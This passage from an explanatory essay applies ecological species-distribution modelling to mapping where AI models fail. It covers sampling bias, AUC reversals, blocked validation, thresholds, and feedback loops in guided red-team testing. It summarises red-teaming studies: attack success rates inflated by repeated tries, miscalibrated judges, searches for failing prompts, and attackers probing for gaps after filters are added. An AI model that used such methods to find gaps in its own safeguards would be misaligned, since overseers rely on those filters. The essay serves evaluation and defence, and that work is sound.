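where the sum runs over the features. It then divides this by the average distance within the training data to give a dissimilarity index. As *waywiser* (2023) explains, a point is outside the area if its index exceeds the 75th percentile of the training data's own index by more than 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Predictions tend to get worse as this distance grows.

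In the example, every tested prompt has others with the same features, so the training distances and the cut-off are all zero. The untested region is at a distance of 1 from the nearest tested prompts, so the method correctly marks it as outside.

When an analyst applies this to prompts, the reference data should be the prompts that people tested. A background drawn from real use may contain thousands of long Swahili prompts whose answers nobody ever checked, and comparing against it would make Swahili look familiar. The scale of each feature also matters. If length is in words and language is 0 or 1, a difference of two words counts for more than a change of language. Poisot avoids this in *Conformal Prediction quantifies the uncertainty of Species Distribution Models* by rescaling every variable to the same spread before measuring distance.

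Poisot also uses conformal prediction, which can return "unsure" instead of a prediction. It compares a model's score for a new site with its scores at sites where the outcome is known, and returns "unsure" if both presence and absence remain credible. An analyst applying it to an AI model would need some known successes. The method also relies on new cases resembling the old ones, and Poisot notes that it may become less relevant as conditions become more novel. It is therefore better at finding uncertain prompts in familiar regions than at replacing a measure of novelty.

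A pattern may also fail to hold for cases close to the data. The rewordings that Faghih and colleagues tested would be close to the originals by almost any measure, yet they often changed the result.

### New languages and new tools

If a map has one feature for "not English", it will treat Swahili as an average of whichever other languages people tested. A separate feature for each language avoids that, but then the map has no data for Swahili. An analyst could instead describe each language by a quantity, such as the amount of training text in it, and estimate Swahili's failure rate from languages with similar amounts. This would work only if that quantity is what causes the failures.

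Soley-Guardia and colleagues warn about variables that stand in for the real cause. Elevation often predicts where a species lives because high places are cold, but the temperature at a given elevation depends on latitude, so a rule based on elevation can fail elsewhere. Prompt length measured in characters has a similar weakness. A Chinese prompt needs far fewer characters than an English one with the same content, so a map fitted to English prompts would misclassify long Chinese prompts as short.

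A new tool is a harder case. If an assistant gains the ability to send email, its earlier records contain no information about the effect of that ability. A novelty measure that has no feature for the tool will not flag the prompts as unusual either. An analyst could describe tools by shared properties, such as whether they read text written by strangers or can delete files, and predict from older tools with the same properties. That is a reasonable way to guess where problems might be, but the analyst should still mark the new tool's region as untested.

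In Saban's results for longer conversations, 162 of 363 test cases formed a group on which all five models failed, and most of these were six turns deep. Some of the groups had no counterpart among single questions, so a map made from single prompts would not have shown those failures, however well the analyst had corrected it.

### New model versions

Ecologists often fit a model to today's climate and use it to predict where a species could live later in the century, assuming that the species' needs stay the same. Launching an unchanged assistant in a new country is similar, because only the prompts change. After an update, people may send the same prompts as before, but the assistant responds to them differently. Novelty measures only compare prompts, so they would not detect this change, even if it had made the old map useless. Using the old map after an update is more like using one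 species' map to predict where a related species lives.

It is an open question how closely related two versions of a model are in this sense. Munshi and colleagues compared their grids for five further models. Of the cells that appeared in the grid of either Haiku 3.5 or Haiku 4.5, two versions of the same Anthropic model, half appeared in both. For pairs of models from different companies, the share was between 53% and 69%. The older version was therefore no better a guide to the newer one than a competitor's model. But these searches were short and filled less than 30% of the grid, and the results for Haiku 3.5 varied greatly between runs, so some of the mismatch may be due to chance.

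Evidence suggests that some of the pattern carries over between models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how similarly 38 models write by testing how well their answers compress together. Models that wrote more alike gave the same wrong answers more often on all ten benchmarks, but the association was modest, with an average partial correlation of about 0.2 in magnitude. Saban cites earlier work in which predictions based on similar models got worse for stronger models. This case matters most to developers because new versions are usually stronger than the models before them.

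An analyst with few records for a new version could start from the old map. Phillips and colleagues' FactorBiasOut chooses the distribution closest to the distribution of testing. The analyst could replace the testing distribution with the old failure rates multiplied by the new testing effort, so that the map departs from the old pattern only where new failures require it. This extension of the ecological method is untested, and it would be slow to remove a weakness that the developer had fixed.

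A new version of an AI model also resembles a species that is still spreading and is missing from many places that would suit it. A species distribution model will wrongly treat those places as unsuitable, so Soley-Guardia and colleagues recommend leaving out regions the species has not been able to reach. Similarly, the background for a new version should contain only prompts sent to that version, because nobody could have recorded its failures on prompts sent to earlier ones. Unlike a spreading species, which really is absent from the places it hasn't reached, a new version has its weaknesses from the day of release, and only people's knowledge of them spreads.

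The comparison with species also fails when developers repair reported failures, because the repairs change where failures occur. The nearest case in ecology is a pest that people remove wherever someone reports it. In the original four-region example, the uncorrected map showed long English prompts as the riskiest because they had 120 of the 215 recorded failures. If the developer uses that map and fixes nine in ten of the failures in that region, its failure rate falls from 4% to 0.4%, the lowest of the four, but the old map still shows it as the riskiest. Long prompts in other languages still fail 8% of the time.

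Rerunning old failures once is a poor way to check a repair. If the assistant fails at random on 4% of long English prompts, only about five of the 120 recorded failures would recur on a second run, even if the developer had changed nothing. It is fairer to run the old prompts several times through both the original and repaired versions, or to try new prompts from the same region. New prompts also show whether the repair works beyond the exact wording in the report.

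Attackers make a failure map go out of date even if the model stays the same. Unlike plants in an ecological survey, they look for gaps, and they try other attacks when a developer blocks one kind. This can change both the mix of prompts and the failure rate within a region.

Munshi and colleagues put three protective filters in front of Llama-3-8B, one at a time, and reran their search with each. With the strictest filter, only 27% of the cells that had failed before were still failing. This could easily be misread as a large improvement, because nearly all the cells that no longer counted as failing were empty. The search had filled only about 117 cells, and about 107 of those were failing. The filter may have made the empty cells safe, or the search may not have reached them, and a more persistent attacker might.

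## How to tell whether a failure map is right

The usual way to check a predictive model is to fit it to part of the data and see how well it predicts the rest. When the data are failure reports, both parts have the same gaps. If nobody tried a kind of prompt, it is missing from both, so a wrong map can score better than a right one.

### A test that favours the wrong map

Suppose an analyst tests two maps of the four-region example against an even background, using new failures that the testers collected in the same way as before. One is the biased map, which Maxent fitted to the original 215 failures with an even background. The other is the true map, which ranks the regions by their actual failure rates.

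| Region | Share of new failure reports | Share of background | Rank on biased map | Rank on true map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 27.9% | 25% | 2 | 4 |
| English, long | 55.8% | 25% | 1 | 2 |
| Other language, short | 7.0% | 25% | 4 | 3 |
| Other language, long | 9.3% | 25% | 3 | 1 |

The AUC is the chance that a map scores a random failure above a random background prompt, with a tie counting as half. A failure in a map's top region scores above the 75% of background prompts in other regions and ties with the 25% in its own, which makes 0.875. For the second, third and fourth regions, the figures are 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. Weighting these by the shares of failure reports gives

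Biased map: 0.558 × 0.875 + 0.279 × 0.625 + 0.093 × 0.375 + 0.070 × 0.125 = 0.71

True map: 0.093 × 0.875 + 0.558 × 0.625 + 0.070 × 0.375 + 0.279 × 0.125 = 0.49

The true map does slightly worse than guessing. The biased map scores 0.71, the highest possible here, because it ranks the regions by how many reports they produce, which is what this test measures.

Now suppose that someone runs 10,000 new prompts, 2,500 from each region, and checks every answer. There should be 375 failures and 9,625 successes. On the true map, a failure on a long prompt in another language scores above the 7,325 successes in the other regions and ties with the 2,300 in its own, which makes 0.881. The same calculation for every region gives

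True map: 0.533 × 0.881 + 0.267 × 0.636 + 0.133 × 0.384 + 0.067 × 0.129 = 0.70

Biased map: 0.267 × 0.875 + 0.067 × 0.622 + 0.533 × 0.374 + 0.133 × 0.127 = 0.49

The table adds a third map, which shows only how many prompts the testers tried in each region and contains no information about failures.

| Map | New failure reports against even background | Random prompts, every answer checked |
|---|---|---|
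| Biased | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| True | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Testing effort only | 0.63 | 0.34 |

The choice of comparison prompts causes the reversal. If the testers had also kept their successes and the analyst compared the new failures with them, the true map would score 0.68 and the biased map 0.60, even though the testing was just as uneven. A background with the same mix of prompts as the testing gives the same two scores. An analyst who knows the testing effort can therefore correct both the map and the test of it. But if the analyst guesses the effort wrongly and uses that guess for both, they will share the same error, and the analyst may not notice.

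*Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves that testing against unlabelled cases ranks classifiers correctly, given enough data, if every positive case has the same chance of being recorded. With even testing, for example, the true map would score 0.69 against the background and 0.70 against real successes. The first score is slightly lower because the background includes some failures.

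### The reversal in wildlife data

Phillips and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. Correcting Maxent with a target-group background raised its average AUC from 0.7276 to 0.7569 when they tested it against surveys that recorded absences. When they kept the same presences but replaced the absences with random sites from the whole region, the corrected models scored 0.7168 and the uncorrected models scored 0.8201.

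The surveyors had mostly visited the same kinds of places as the original collectors. The correction lowers a map's scores in heavily searched places relative to the rest of the region, so the surveyed presences stand out less from random sites. Phillips and colleagues suggest this may explain why Lütolf and co-authors reported in 2006 that a similar correction made their models worse.

In *Where Climate Change and Sampling Bias Collide*, Wightman, Eckert and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on land vertebrates in Canada, where most records come from the south. They began with 718 species and kept the 698 for which they could fit every model. They modelled each species with Maxent and with boosted regression trees, using each method without correction and with three different corrections.

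They then tested the models' predictions against the 30% of records they had held back for 692 species, complete species lists from national parks for 548 species, and expert range maps for 541 species. The table shows how much each correction changed the standardised score compared with no correction. It reverses the signs for the range-map measure, which is a distance, so lower is better.

| Correction | Held-back records | Park species lists | Expert range maps |
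|---|---|---|---|
| Search effort as a feature | −0.42 | +0.55 | +0.74 |
| Target-group background | −0.81 | +0.44 | +0.58 |
| Target-group background, weighted by number of records | −0.86 | +0.45 | +0.54 |

Every correction seemed to make the models worse when tested on the held-back records but better when tested on either kind of independent data. An analyst who had only the held-back records would have chosen the uncorrected models.

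However, the maps that scored best on the independent data may still be wrong. Maps that used search effort as a feature scored highest on both independent tests, but they predicted an average of 127 species per map cell, compared with 46 for the target-group background and 18 for no correction. They also showed nearly as many species in the north as in the south, which Wightman and colleagues consider unrealistic. The park test probably missed this because its measures depend mainly on whether a map ranks the parks correctly for each species, not on whether its probabilities are too high overall.

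The eight models disagreed most where there were few records. The records covered 18% of the range of temperature and rainfall conditions in Canada, compared with 62% in the United States. A failure map could have the same weakness in languages that few people have tested, even if it scores well elsewhere.

A much larger benchmark also supports correction. Arens, van Tiel and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, fitted models to 89.8 million presence-only records of 5,771 plant species and evaluated them on 53,336 plots where botanists had listed every species. They used a fifth of the plots to choose settings and the rest for the final scores. A neural network averaged an AUC of 0.801 with a random background and 0.855 with a target-group background. The best models of each type differed little, with 0.859 for a random forest, 0.858 for a neural network and 0.845 for Maxent. The benchmark does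 not include presence-only tests of the same models, so it does not show the reversal.

Arens and colleagues also show that an average can hide larger gains for poorly sampled species. They grouped species by how much of their range people had searched and how often people recorded them in the searched areas. Improvements to the neural network's data and training raised its AUC by 0.025 on average, and by 0.067 for species in the lowest tenth on both measures. A failure map likewise needs separate scores for heavily and lightly tested regions, because a single average over mostly English prompts is a poor measure of how well the map works for other languages.

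Even a survey can record a species as absent where it is present. The median plot in the benchmark covered 100 square metres, while the models predicted for squares a kilometre wide, so a plant missing from the plot could still grow elsewhere in the square. Arens and colleagues found that these false absences changed the models' scores but not their ranking. Similarly, an assistant that has answered a prompt correctly only once may still fail on it another time.

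### What AUC leaves out

AUC depends only on the order of a map's scores. In the four-region example, a map that showed relative failure rates of 1 : 16 : 4 : 64 instead of 1 : 4 : 2 : 8 would have the same AUC of 0.70, because the order is the same. Scaled to the correct average of 3.75%, it would predict 2, 28, 7 and 113 failures in 1,000 prompts from each region, when the real numbers would be about 10, 40, 20 and 80.

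A map is calibrated if its predicted failure rates match the observed ones. To check this, an analyst groups the test prompts by predicted rate and compares each group's predicted rate with the share of its prompts that failed. This check matters for Maxent because its maps can exaggerate the differences between places, as Dinnage and Warren found with wildlife.

AUC also depends on how much the failure rates differ between regions, so there is no AUC that every good map should reach. The true map scores only 0.70 because chance decides which prompts fail within each region. If an assistant failed equally often everywhere, a perfect map of its failure rates would score 0.5.

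Ecologists still often grade maps on a fixed scale. *Optimized MaxEnt modeling predicts the distribution change of Chaenomeles speciosa (Sweet) Nakai* (2026), a study of a flowering quince in China, tests its model on a random quarter of the records and rates an AUC of 0.90 to 1.00 as "excellent" and 0.60 to 0.70 as "poor". On that scale, the true failure map would be on the border between poor and fair, while the biased map, tested on new failure reports, would be fair.

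Adding easy comparison points, such as greetings, to a background of prompts also raises the score. Arens and colleagues avoided this by scoring each plant only within its native range, since it is easy to predict that an alpine flower is absent from the Sahara. In simulations, Vernon, Yaworsky and colleagues (2020) found that using pseudo-absences instead of true absences also biased the AUC, more in some environments than in others (*Bias in presence-absence evaluations for presence-only species distribution models*).

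Small samples add uncertainty. *Recorded and predicted occurrence of slime moulds (Eumycetozoa) in Poland* (2026) gives a median AUC of 0.83 for 101 species, but individual values range from 0.43 to 1.00, and more than half of the species had fewer than 10 distinct records. The study treats the maps of those species as exploratory, even where the AUC is high.

A random test of a failure map can also be too small. A sample of 400 prompts from the four regions should contain about 15 failures. The true map should beat the biased one by 0.21, but with so few failures that is only about 2.1 standard errors, so roughly four in ten tests would be inconclusive. With 1,000 prompts, the same difference is about 3.4 standard errors, and fewer than one test in ten would be inconclusive.

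The Boyce index is an alternative that needs no absences. The analyst splits the map into bands by score and, for each band, divides its share of the held-back records by its share of the background. The analyst then calculates the rank correlation between this ratio and the score across the bands. The index is 1 if the ratio rises with every band and around 0 if the ratio shows no trend.

This index has the same weakness as AUC when testing is uneven. With the new failure reports and an even background, the ratios are 1.12 for short English prompts, 2.23 for long English ones, 0.28 for short prompts in other languages and 0.37 for long ones. The biased map ranks the regions in the order of these ratios, so its index is 1, while the true map's index is 0. With a background that matches the testing, the two values swap. The index can also fail to give a value, as it did for every model in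 the slime mould study, which left AUC as the only measure.

These problems are common. In *Standards for distribution models in biodiversity assessments*, Araújo, Anderson and colleagues scored 400 studies from a 20-year period against best-practice standards and found low adequacy overall. Model building had improved markedly over time, but evaluation had improved less.

### Paintings and held-out blocks

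Held-back records may also be nearly identical to the records used for fitting. Suppose 200 failure reports consist of 20 attacks, each reported ten times with slight changes. If an analyst holds back a random 30%, almost every held-back report will have a near copy among the rest. A model could then score well by recognising the wording of those 20 attacks, without learning anything about other prompts.

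In *Paintings predict the distribution of species* (2018), Fourcade and co-authors laid 20 paintings over a map of Europe and its surroundings and used the colours at each location as if they were environmental measurements. They fitted species distribution models to the paintings, and others to 20 real variables describing climate and terrain. The painting models scored well. For one land snail, they beat the models using real variables on AUC and on a second measure when the records were split at random, as shown in a figure reproduced in *A modern method of multiple working hypotheses to improve inference in ecology*.

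Paintings can predict where a species is recorded because nearby points on a canvas usually have similar colours, and a species' records usually cluster. With 20 paintings, a model can find a combination of colours that marks out the clusters, and a random split puts records from each cluster in both the training and test sets. An analyst of AI failures could run a similar check by assigning a few random numbers to each group of near-identical prompts and fitting a map to those numbers alone. If that map scores as well as the real one, the real map's score may come from having near-identical prompts in both sets.

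Ecologists guard against this by dividing the land into large blocks and holding out whole blocks for testing. *Flexible species distribution modelling methods perform well on spatially separated testing data* (Valavi, Elith and colleagues, 2023) compared this with random splitting for the 171 species that had enough data to divide into blocks. Ranked by AUC, a model that averaged the predictions of five methods came first most often on the separate blocks, but every method came first for at least a few species under either kind of split.

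For prompts, a block could be an attack and all its variants, or everything from one tester or in one language. The choice should depend on how people will use the map. To judge whether the map will work on new attacks in familiar languages, the analyst should hold out attacks. Holding out a language is a harder test, because the map may then have to extrapolate. Valavi and colleagues counted the test sites whose conditions fell outside the range of the training data, so that readers could see how much extrapolation each test involved.

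Holding out blocks does not correct for uneven testing. If the 215 failures came from ten testers with the same habits, and the analyst held out one tester at a time, the biased map would still average an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.49 for the true map.

Holding out a region can even make a correct assumption look wrong. Suppose the analyst holds out long prompts in other languages and assumes that length has the same effect in every language. The other three regions have 60, 120 and 15 recorded failures, so the assumption predicts 15 × 120/60 = 30 in the held-out region, which has only 20. The assumption is correct and the shortfall comes from the testing, but the analyst might conclude that length matters less in other languages. With the full log, the same assumption predicts exactly 20 failures.

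### Turning scores into regions

A developer who wants a list of regions to block or send for human review has to choose a threshold. Dorm, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Binary Species Range Maps*, tested how much this choice matters. They turned scores from a neural network fitted to iNaturalist records into ranges for 2,418 species with expert maps. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of the predicted range that is correct with the share of the real range that the map covers.

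| How the threshold is set | Mean F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Average of the model's scores | 37.7 |
| 0.5 for every species | 40.2 |
| Lowest score at any recorded presence | 54.3 |
| Best single value for all species, chosen using the expert maps | 55.2 |
| Best separation of presences from places with other species' records | 59.7 |
| Score that excludes the lowest 5% of recorded presences | 60.8 |

Every row used the same model, and the highest F1 that thresholds could achieve was 67.2%. A threshold of 0.5 did badly because the model's scores were poorly calibrated and mostly very low.

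Using a cutoff of 0.5 on a Maxent failure map would be just as arbitrary. In the evenly tested example, that cutoff would flag only long prompts in other languages on the logistic scale, but long prompts in every language on the cloglog scale. The rule that did best for species doesn't suit failures either. It relies on few real presences lying in the lowest-scoring areas, but 28% of the original failure records are on short English prompts, the safest kind. On the true map, the rule would flag all four regions.

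A better threshold for failures comes from the costs of checking and of missing a failure. Suppose a human check costs $1 and catches every failure, and an uncaught failure costs $30. Checking is worthwhile where the failure rate is above 1 in 30, or 3.3%, so the developer should check long prompts in every language. If an uncaught failure costs $15 instead, the threshold is 6.7%, and only long prompts in other languages need checking. Applying this threshold requires actual failure rates, not relative ones.

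The developer should also look at missed failures and false alarms separately. *The Use of a Predictive Habitat Model and a Fuzzy Logic Approach* attributes this advice to Lobo and co-authors. In the random test of 10,000 prompts, flagging all long prompts would catch 300 of the 375 failures but also flag 4,700 prompts that the assistant answered well. Although the map is exactly right, its F1 is only 11%, because most prompts succeed even in the riskiest region.

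### An adequate test for an AI failure map

An adequate test uses new prompts that nobody chose for their likelihood of causing a failure, and records successes as well as failures. The analyst should finalize the map before the test and run the prompts on the same version of the model that the map describes. The prompts can be sampled from real use or evenly from each region of the map, as long as the analyst says which and judges the map for the purpose that sample suits.

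The map should also beat simpler ones. In the four-region example, a map that uses only length has an AUC of 0.66 on the random test, compared with 0.70 for the true map. Most of the true map's AUC therefore comes from length, and reporting only the 0.70 would make the other feature seem more useful than it is.

In red teaming, the attack success rate is the share of attempts in which attackers make a model misbehave. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing two such rates is meaningful only if both accurately measure the same thing. Testers therefore have to define what counts as success, which requests the rate covers, and under what conditions they make the attempts.

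One published comparison reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another, but the first method had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 responses from an older Llama model to each of 160 requests, with the randomness set high and without using any attack method. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

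Repeated tries would also distort a test of a failure map. Counting several runs as a failure if any one of them fails makes the regions look more alike, as larger batches of prompts do, so the analyst should count the share of runs that fail.

The judge that marks the answers can also introduce error. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each misbehave on half of all requests, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates of misbehavior would still be 60% and 46% if the judge caught 90% of the first model's bad answers and wrongly flagged 30% of its good ones, but caught 76% of the second model's bad answers and wrongly flagged 16% of its good ones. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method.

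Anyone testing a failure map should check the judge's accuracy in each region. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures in English and 30% in other languages. The true map and the biased map would both score 0.63 on the random test, so even a well-chosen sample could not show which was better. People who read the relevant languages should mark some of the answers in every region, including answers that the judge passed.

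The test also needs requests whose answers would break a policy. The 160 included questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly did. A failure map tested on requests that break no rules would show where the model is helpful rather than where it fails.

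The rarer a failure is, the more prompts a test needs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that fails on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 random prompts without a failure. So if a map puts a region's failure rate below 1%, about 300 random prompts from that region without a failure are good evidence for it. Testing for a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts, and for a rate below 1 in 100,000, about 300,000.

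Skilled attackers can find rare failures with far fewer attempts, but Kaur points out that a high success rate alone is weak evidence. If an attack works 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe models, a tester can't tell from the result which kind of model they have. Likewise, an attack that works equally well in every region of a map can't show which regions are riskier.

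## Using the map to choose the next tests

A developer can use a failure map to choose further tests without knowing exact failure rates. The map only has to help testers find failures they would otherwise have missed.

A biased map can be worse than no map. Suppose the testers in the four-region example have 1,000 more prompts to run. They could split the prompts among the regions as they did before, evenly, or in proportion to the relative failure rates on a map.

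| How testers split 1,000 prompts | English, short | English, long | Other, short | Other, long | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 600 | 300 | 75 | 25 | 22 |
| By the biased map | 292 | 545 | 57 | 106 | 34 |
| Evenly | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 38 |
| By the true map | 67 | 267 | 133 | 533 | 57 |

With the biased map, the testers find more failures than they would with their old habits, mainly because they run more long prompts. But they would have found slightly more by ignoring the map and testing every region equally. A developer who compared the map only with the old habits would think it was working well.

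### Surveys guided by a map

For more than 20 years, ecologists have used maps to look for unknown populations. In 2003 Chris Raxworthy and colleagues published maps of 11 chameleon species in Madagascar. NASA's *Uncovering Chameleons* describes how they made the maps. They used museum records and satellite data to run GARP, the rule-searching program that Phillips and colleagues later compared with Maxent, 100 times for each species, and kept the ten best models. At 11 test sites, models based on records since 1988 correctly predicted whether a species was present or absent in 85% of cases, compared with 75% for models based on records from before 1978.

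For four of the species, the models also marked areas where the researchers were fairly sure the species did not live. These areas overlapped and contained seven chameleon species new to science. Intensive surveys elsewhere on the island had found only two. The equivalent for an assistant would be a map of invented citations that marks a region where the assistant invents none but makes some other mistake that nobody had listed.

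However, nobody had used the maps to decide where to search. The team had collected the specimens on earlier expeditions, and Raxworthy noticed the match while identifying them. Seven against two is also hard to interpret without knowing how long people searched in each area.

Later surveys did follow a map. *Using Niche-Based Models to Improve the Sampling of Rare Species* (Guisan 2006) reports new populations of an endangered Swiss plant in remote places that a model had rated highly. In a simulation from the same paper, model-guided sampling did 1.8 to 4 times as well as simple random sampling, depending on the measure. *Maxent-directed field surveys identify new populations of narrowly endemic habitat specialists* reports five new populations of one crayfish species and 16 of another. But a count of discoveries doesn't measure how much a map helped unless someone also searches without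 it.

Aizpurua, Cantú-Salazar and colleagues (2015), in *Reconciling expert judgement and habitat suitability models as tools for guiding sampling*, made that comparison in Luxembourg with the red-backed shrike, a bird of hedges and pasture. They chose three sets of 30 one-kilometre squares:

- Seven bird experts studied the 737 known territories and picked the squares where they expected to find new ones.
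- Maxent ranked the squares using the same records, and the researchers took the highest-ranked ones after removing any with five or more known territories.
- The third set came from the national bird-monitoring scheme, which had drawn squares at random from each type of environment.

Observers walked 2.5 kilometres through each square twice a season for two years. They found the most new territories in the squares chosen with Maxent, fewer in those chosen by experts and far fewer in the random ones. The comparison between Maxent and the experts is more reliable than the comparison with the random squares, because the routes in the Maxent and expert squares all ran through open land suitable for shrikes. The routes in the random squares crossed every kind of habitat, so part of the difference there may come from where the observers walked.

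Such comparisons are rare. Chiffard, Marciau and colleagues, in *Adaptive niche-based sampling to improve ability to find rare and elusive species*, checked 462 studies that cited Guisan's paper. Only 32 had used the method in the field, and only five, including the one on shrikes, had compared it with another method. Guided sampling did better for nine of the 11 species in those five studies. That is encouraging, but researchers may be less likely to publish a survey if the map didn't help.

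Chiffard and colleagues also ran simulations and surveyed two mountain birds in the Pyrenees. Repeated rounds of guided sampling found a species more and more often if it was specialised, or limited to a narrow range of the conditions in the model. An AI failure that occurs only on long prompts with tables should likewise be easier to find than one that could happen anywhere. But guided sampling tended to produce maps that left out more of the places where the species lived, because surveyors who mostly visit places like the known ones learn little about the others.

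No known study has used a presence-only map to choose tests for an AI model. The nearest evidence comes from Munshi and colleagues, who compared their guided search with a random search, using 15,000 prompts for each. On Llama-3-8B, the guided search found 370 failing cells and the random search found 30. On GPT-OSS-20B, the guided search found 146 and the random search found 3.

On Llama, the guided search did better almost entirely because it reached more of the grid. The random search filled only 33 cells, but 30 of them (91%) failed, compared with 94% for the guided search. The random prompts evidently kept falling into the same few cells. The guided search also used the scores of safe answers to decide what to try next, so its success supports guided testing in general more than maps made from failures alone.

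### How a map confirms itself

Guided testing affects which records go into the next map. Suppose two regions both have a 10% failure rate, but the first records happen to include six failures from one and four from the other. In each round, testers split 100 prompts between the regions in proportion to the failures recorded so far, run them, and record only the failures.

The first region gets 60 prompts and should produce six more failures. The second gets 40 and should produce four. The totals are now 12 and 8, so the next round also splits 60 to 40. After 50 rounds, the expected totals are 306 and 204. That difference would be statistically significant by any ordinary test, although the two regions are equally risky.

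Real counts vary, and early luck has a lasting effect. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, describe the process as drawing balls from an urn. Here the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones. For each test, someone draws a ball to choose the region, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if the test finds a failure. When the failure rates are equal, the share of red balls eventually settles at a value *x*, which is a random draw from a beta distribution with density

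f(*x*) ∝ *x*⁵(1 − *x*)³

The exponents are the starting numbers minus one. This distribution averages 60%, but 95% of draws fall between 30% and 86%. The split ends up within five percentage points of even only about one time in five. The failure rate affects how quickly the share settles but not where it settles.

If one region is even slightly riskier, as in Ensign and colleagues' example of rates of 10% and 11%, the urn eventually sends every test there. But this could take more tests than anyone will ever run. Suppose that, at those rates, the safer region starts with the six records and both regions produce exactly the expected number of failures. The riskier region would catch up after about 6,500 tests, but it would take more than 100 trillion tests before it was receiving 90% of them.

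With failure rates of 1% and 4%, the riskier region would reach 90% after about 4,000 tests. A loop can therefore find the worse of two regions fairly quickly when their failure rates are very different. But testers then neglect the other region, and would be slow to notice if an update made it worse.

Automated testers can get stuck in a similar way. Some programs learn to write attacks by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for each success. *RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that one such program wrote mostly about hackers and another mostly about assassins, though both had high success rates. It therefore added a reward for choosing new topics.

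### Evidence from predictive policing

Police forces have used software such as PredPol to predict where crimes will occur. Officers patrol the predicted areas, and the crimes they discover there become data for the next prediction.

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California, and compared its predictions with a simulated population of drug users based on public-health data. As Ensign and colleagues recount, the algorithm repeatedly sent patrols to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions drifted far from the estimated rate of drug crime. The Markup (2021), a news site, adds that the patrols would have fallen disproportionately on Black and Latino neighbourhoods, and that the study did not use predictions PredPol had made for a police force. The study therefore shows what the algorithm can do with biased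 records, but not where officers went.

Ensign and colleagues used the same Oakland data in their urn model. One area had 609 recorded incidents and another had seven, so the first began with 99% of the balls. Based on estimated drug use, it should have received 61% of patrols. They simulated 1,000 days of patrols 1,000 times, with old records gradually expiring, and the first area ended up with all the patrols.

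Residents' crime reports do not depend on where officers patrol. Giving them the same weight as crimes found by officers reduced the error in how patrols were divided but did not eliminate it. User complaints could play the same part in AI testing. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, if two regions have failure rates of 1% and 4% and complaints count as much as testers' findings, the safer region would end up with 13% of the tests instead of the 20% it should get in proportion to its failures.

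Their remedy is to discount discovered crimes in proportion to the patrol effort in each area. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the software discards 90% of the crimes officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In the example that began with six and four records, the first round of testing should find six more failures in the first region and four more in the second. Keeping 40% of the six and 60% of the four adds 2.4 to each region, so the first region's share of the records falls from 60% to 57%. After ten rounds it would be about 52%.

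With this change, the simulated patrols moved towards the correct split. Ensign and colleagues also tested the change on PredPol itself in 300 simulated one-year runs. The ordinary version fluctuated wildly and did not settle on the correct share. With the discounted records, PredPol's predictions still fluctuated, but around the correct share.

Testers can get the same correction without discarding records by dividing failures by the number of prompts. For example, 6 failures in 60 prompts and 4 in 40 are both a rate of 10%. But both versions assume that people discover problems equally well everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may not work if that is untrue. If reviewers overlook most failures in Swahili, neither version will bring testers back to Swahili.

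### A testing plan

Gormley, Forsyth and colleagues (2011), in *Using presence-only and presence–absence data to estimate the current and potential distributions*, show how to use a map to choose survey sites without relying on it completely. They fitted Maxent to 391 chance sightings of sambar deer, an invasive species in the Australian state of Victoria, then chose 80 squares of land to survey. They picked 60 at random, giving squares with higher Maxent scores a better chance of selection, and the other 20 entirely at random.

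They looked for droppings and other signs in all 80 squares, added cameras in half of them, and recorded absences as well as presences. They found deer in 40 squares. A model fitted to these results ranked the squares of Victoria much as Maxent had, which suggested that biases in the sightings had little effect on Maxent's ranking. They could not have checked this with a survey that recorded only presences.

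An AI developer with 1,000 tests per round might use 500 where the map shows the highest failure rates, 300 on random prompts, and 200 in the least-tested regions. This split is a judgement, not a research result, but it resembles what ecologists do. In their simulations, Chiffard and colleagues put seven of every ten new sites inside the area where their model predicted the species and three outside it, partly to limit omissions. *Adaptive sampling for ecological monitoring using biased data* recommends directing new sampling to whatever is most under-represented compared with a simple random sample.

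The guided tests should target new failures, because a map will otherwise lead testers back to the ones they already have. In their field survey, Chiffard and colleagues multiplied each site's predicted score by its distance from the nearest known sighting. Testers could likewise multiply each new prompt's predicted score by its distance from the nearest recorded failure.

Testers need to log every attempt, including the prompt, the model version, the result and the reason for choosing the prompt. Recording the reason lets them separate the random prompts from those chosen using the map. They can also use the random prompts to estimate the overall failure rate and check the map fairly, but the map-guided prompts alone are not enough for either.

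Choosing a share of the prompts at random is not enough if testers don't also log successes. Suppose they split 30% of their prompts evenly between two regions with failure rates of 1% and 4%, divide the rest in proportion to each region's failure records, and keep only the failures. They would never stop testing the safer region, but the riskier one would end up with about 17 times as many records, although its failure rate is only four times as high.

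For the untested regions, the developer needs to know how many prompts are enough. If the failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of at least one failure, *n* must be at least

log 0.05 / log(1 − *r*)

This gives 36 tests for a failure rate of 8% and Kaur's figure of 299 for a rate of 1%. The last column of the table assumes that reviewers notice 90% of failures in English and 30% in other languages, as in an earlier example.

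| Region | Failure rate | Tests if reviewers notice every failure | Tests if they miss some |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 1% | 299 | 332 |
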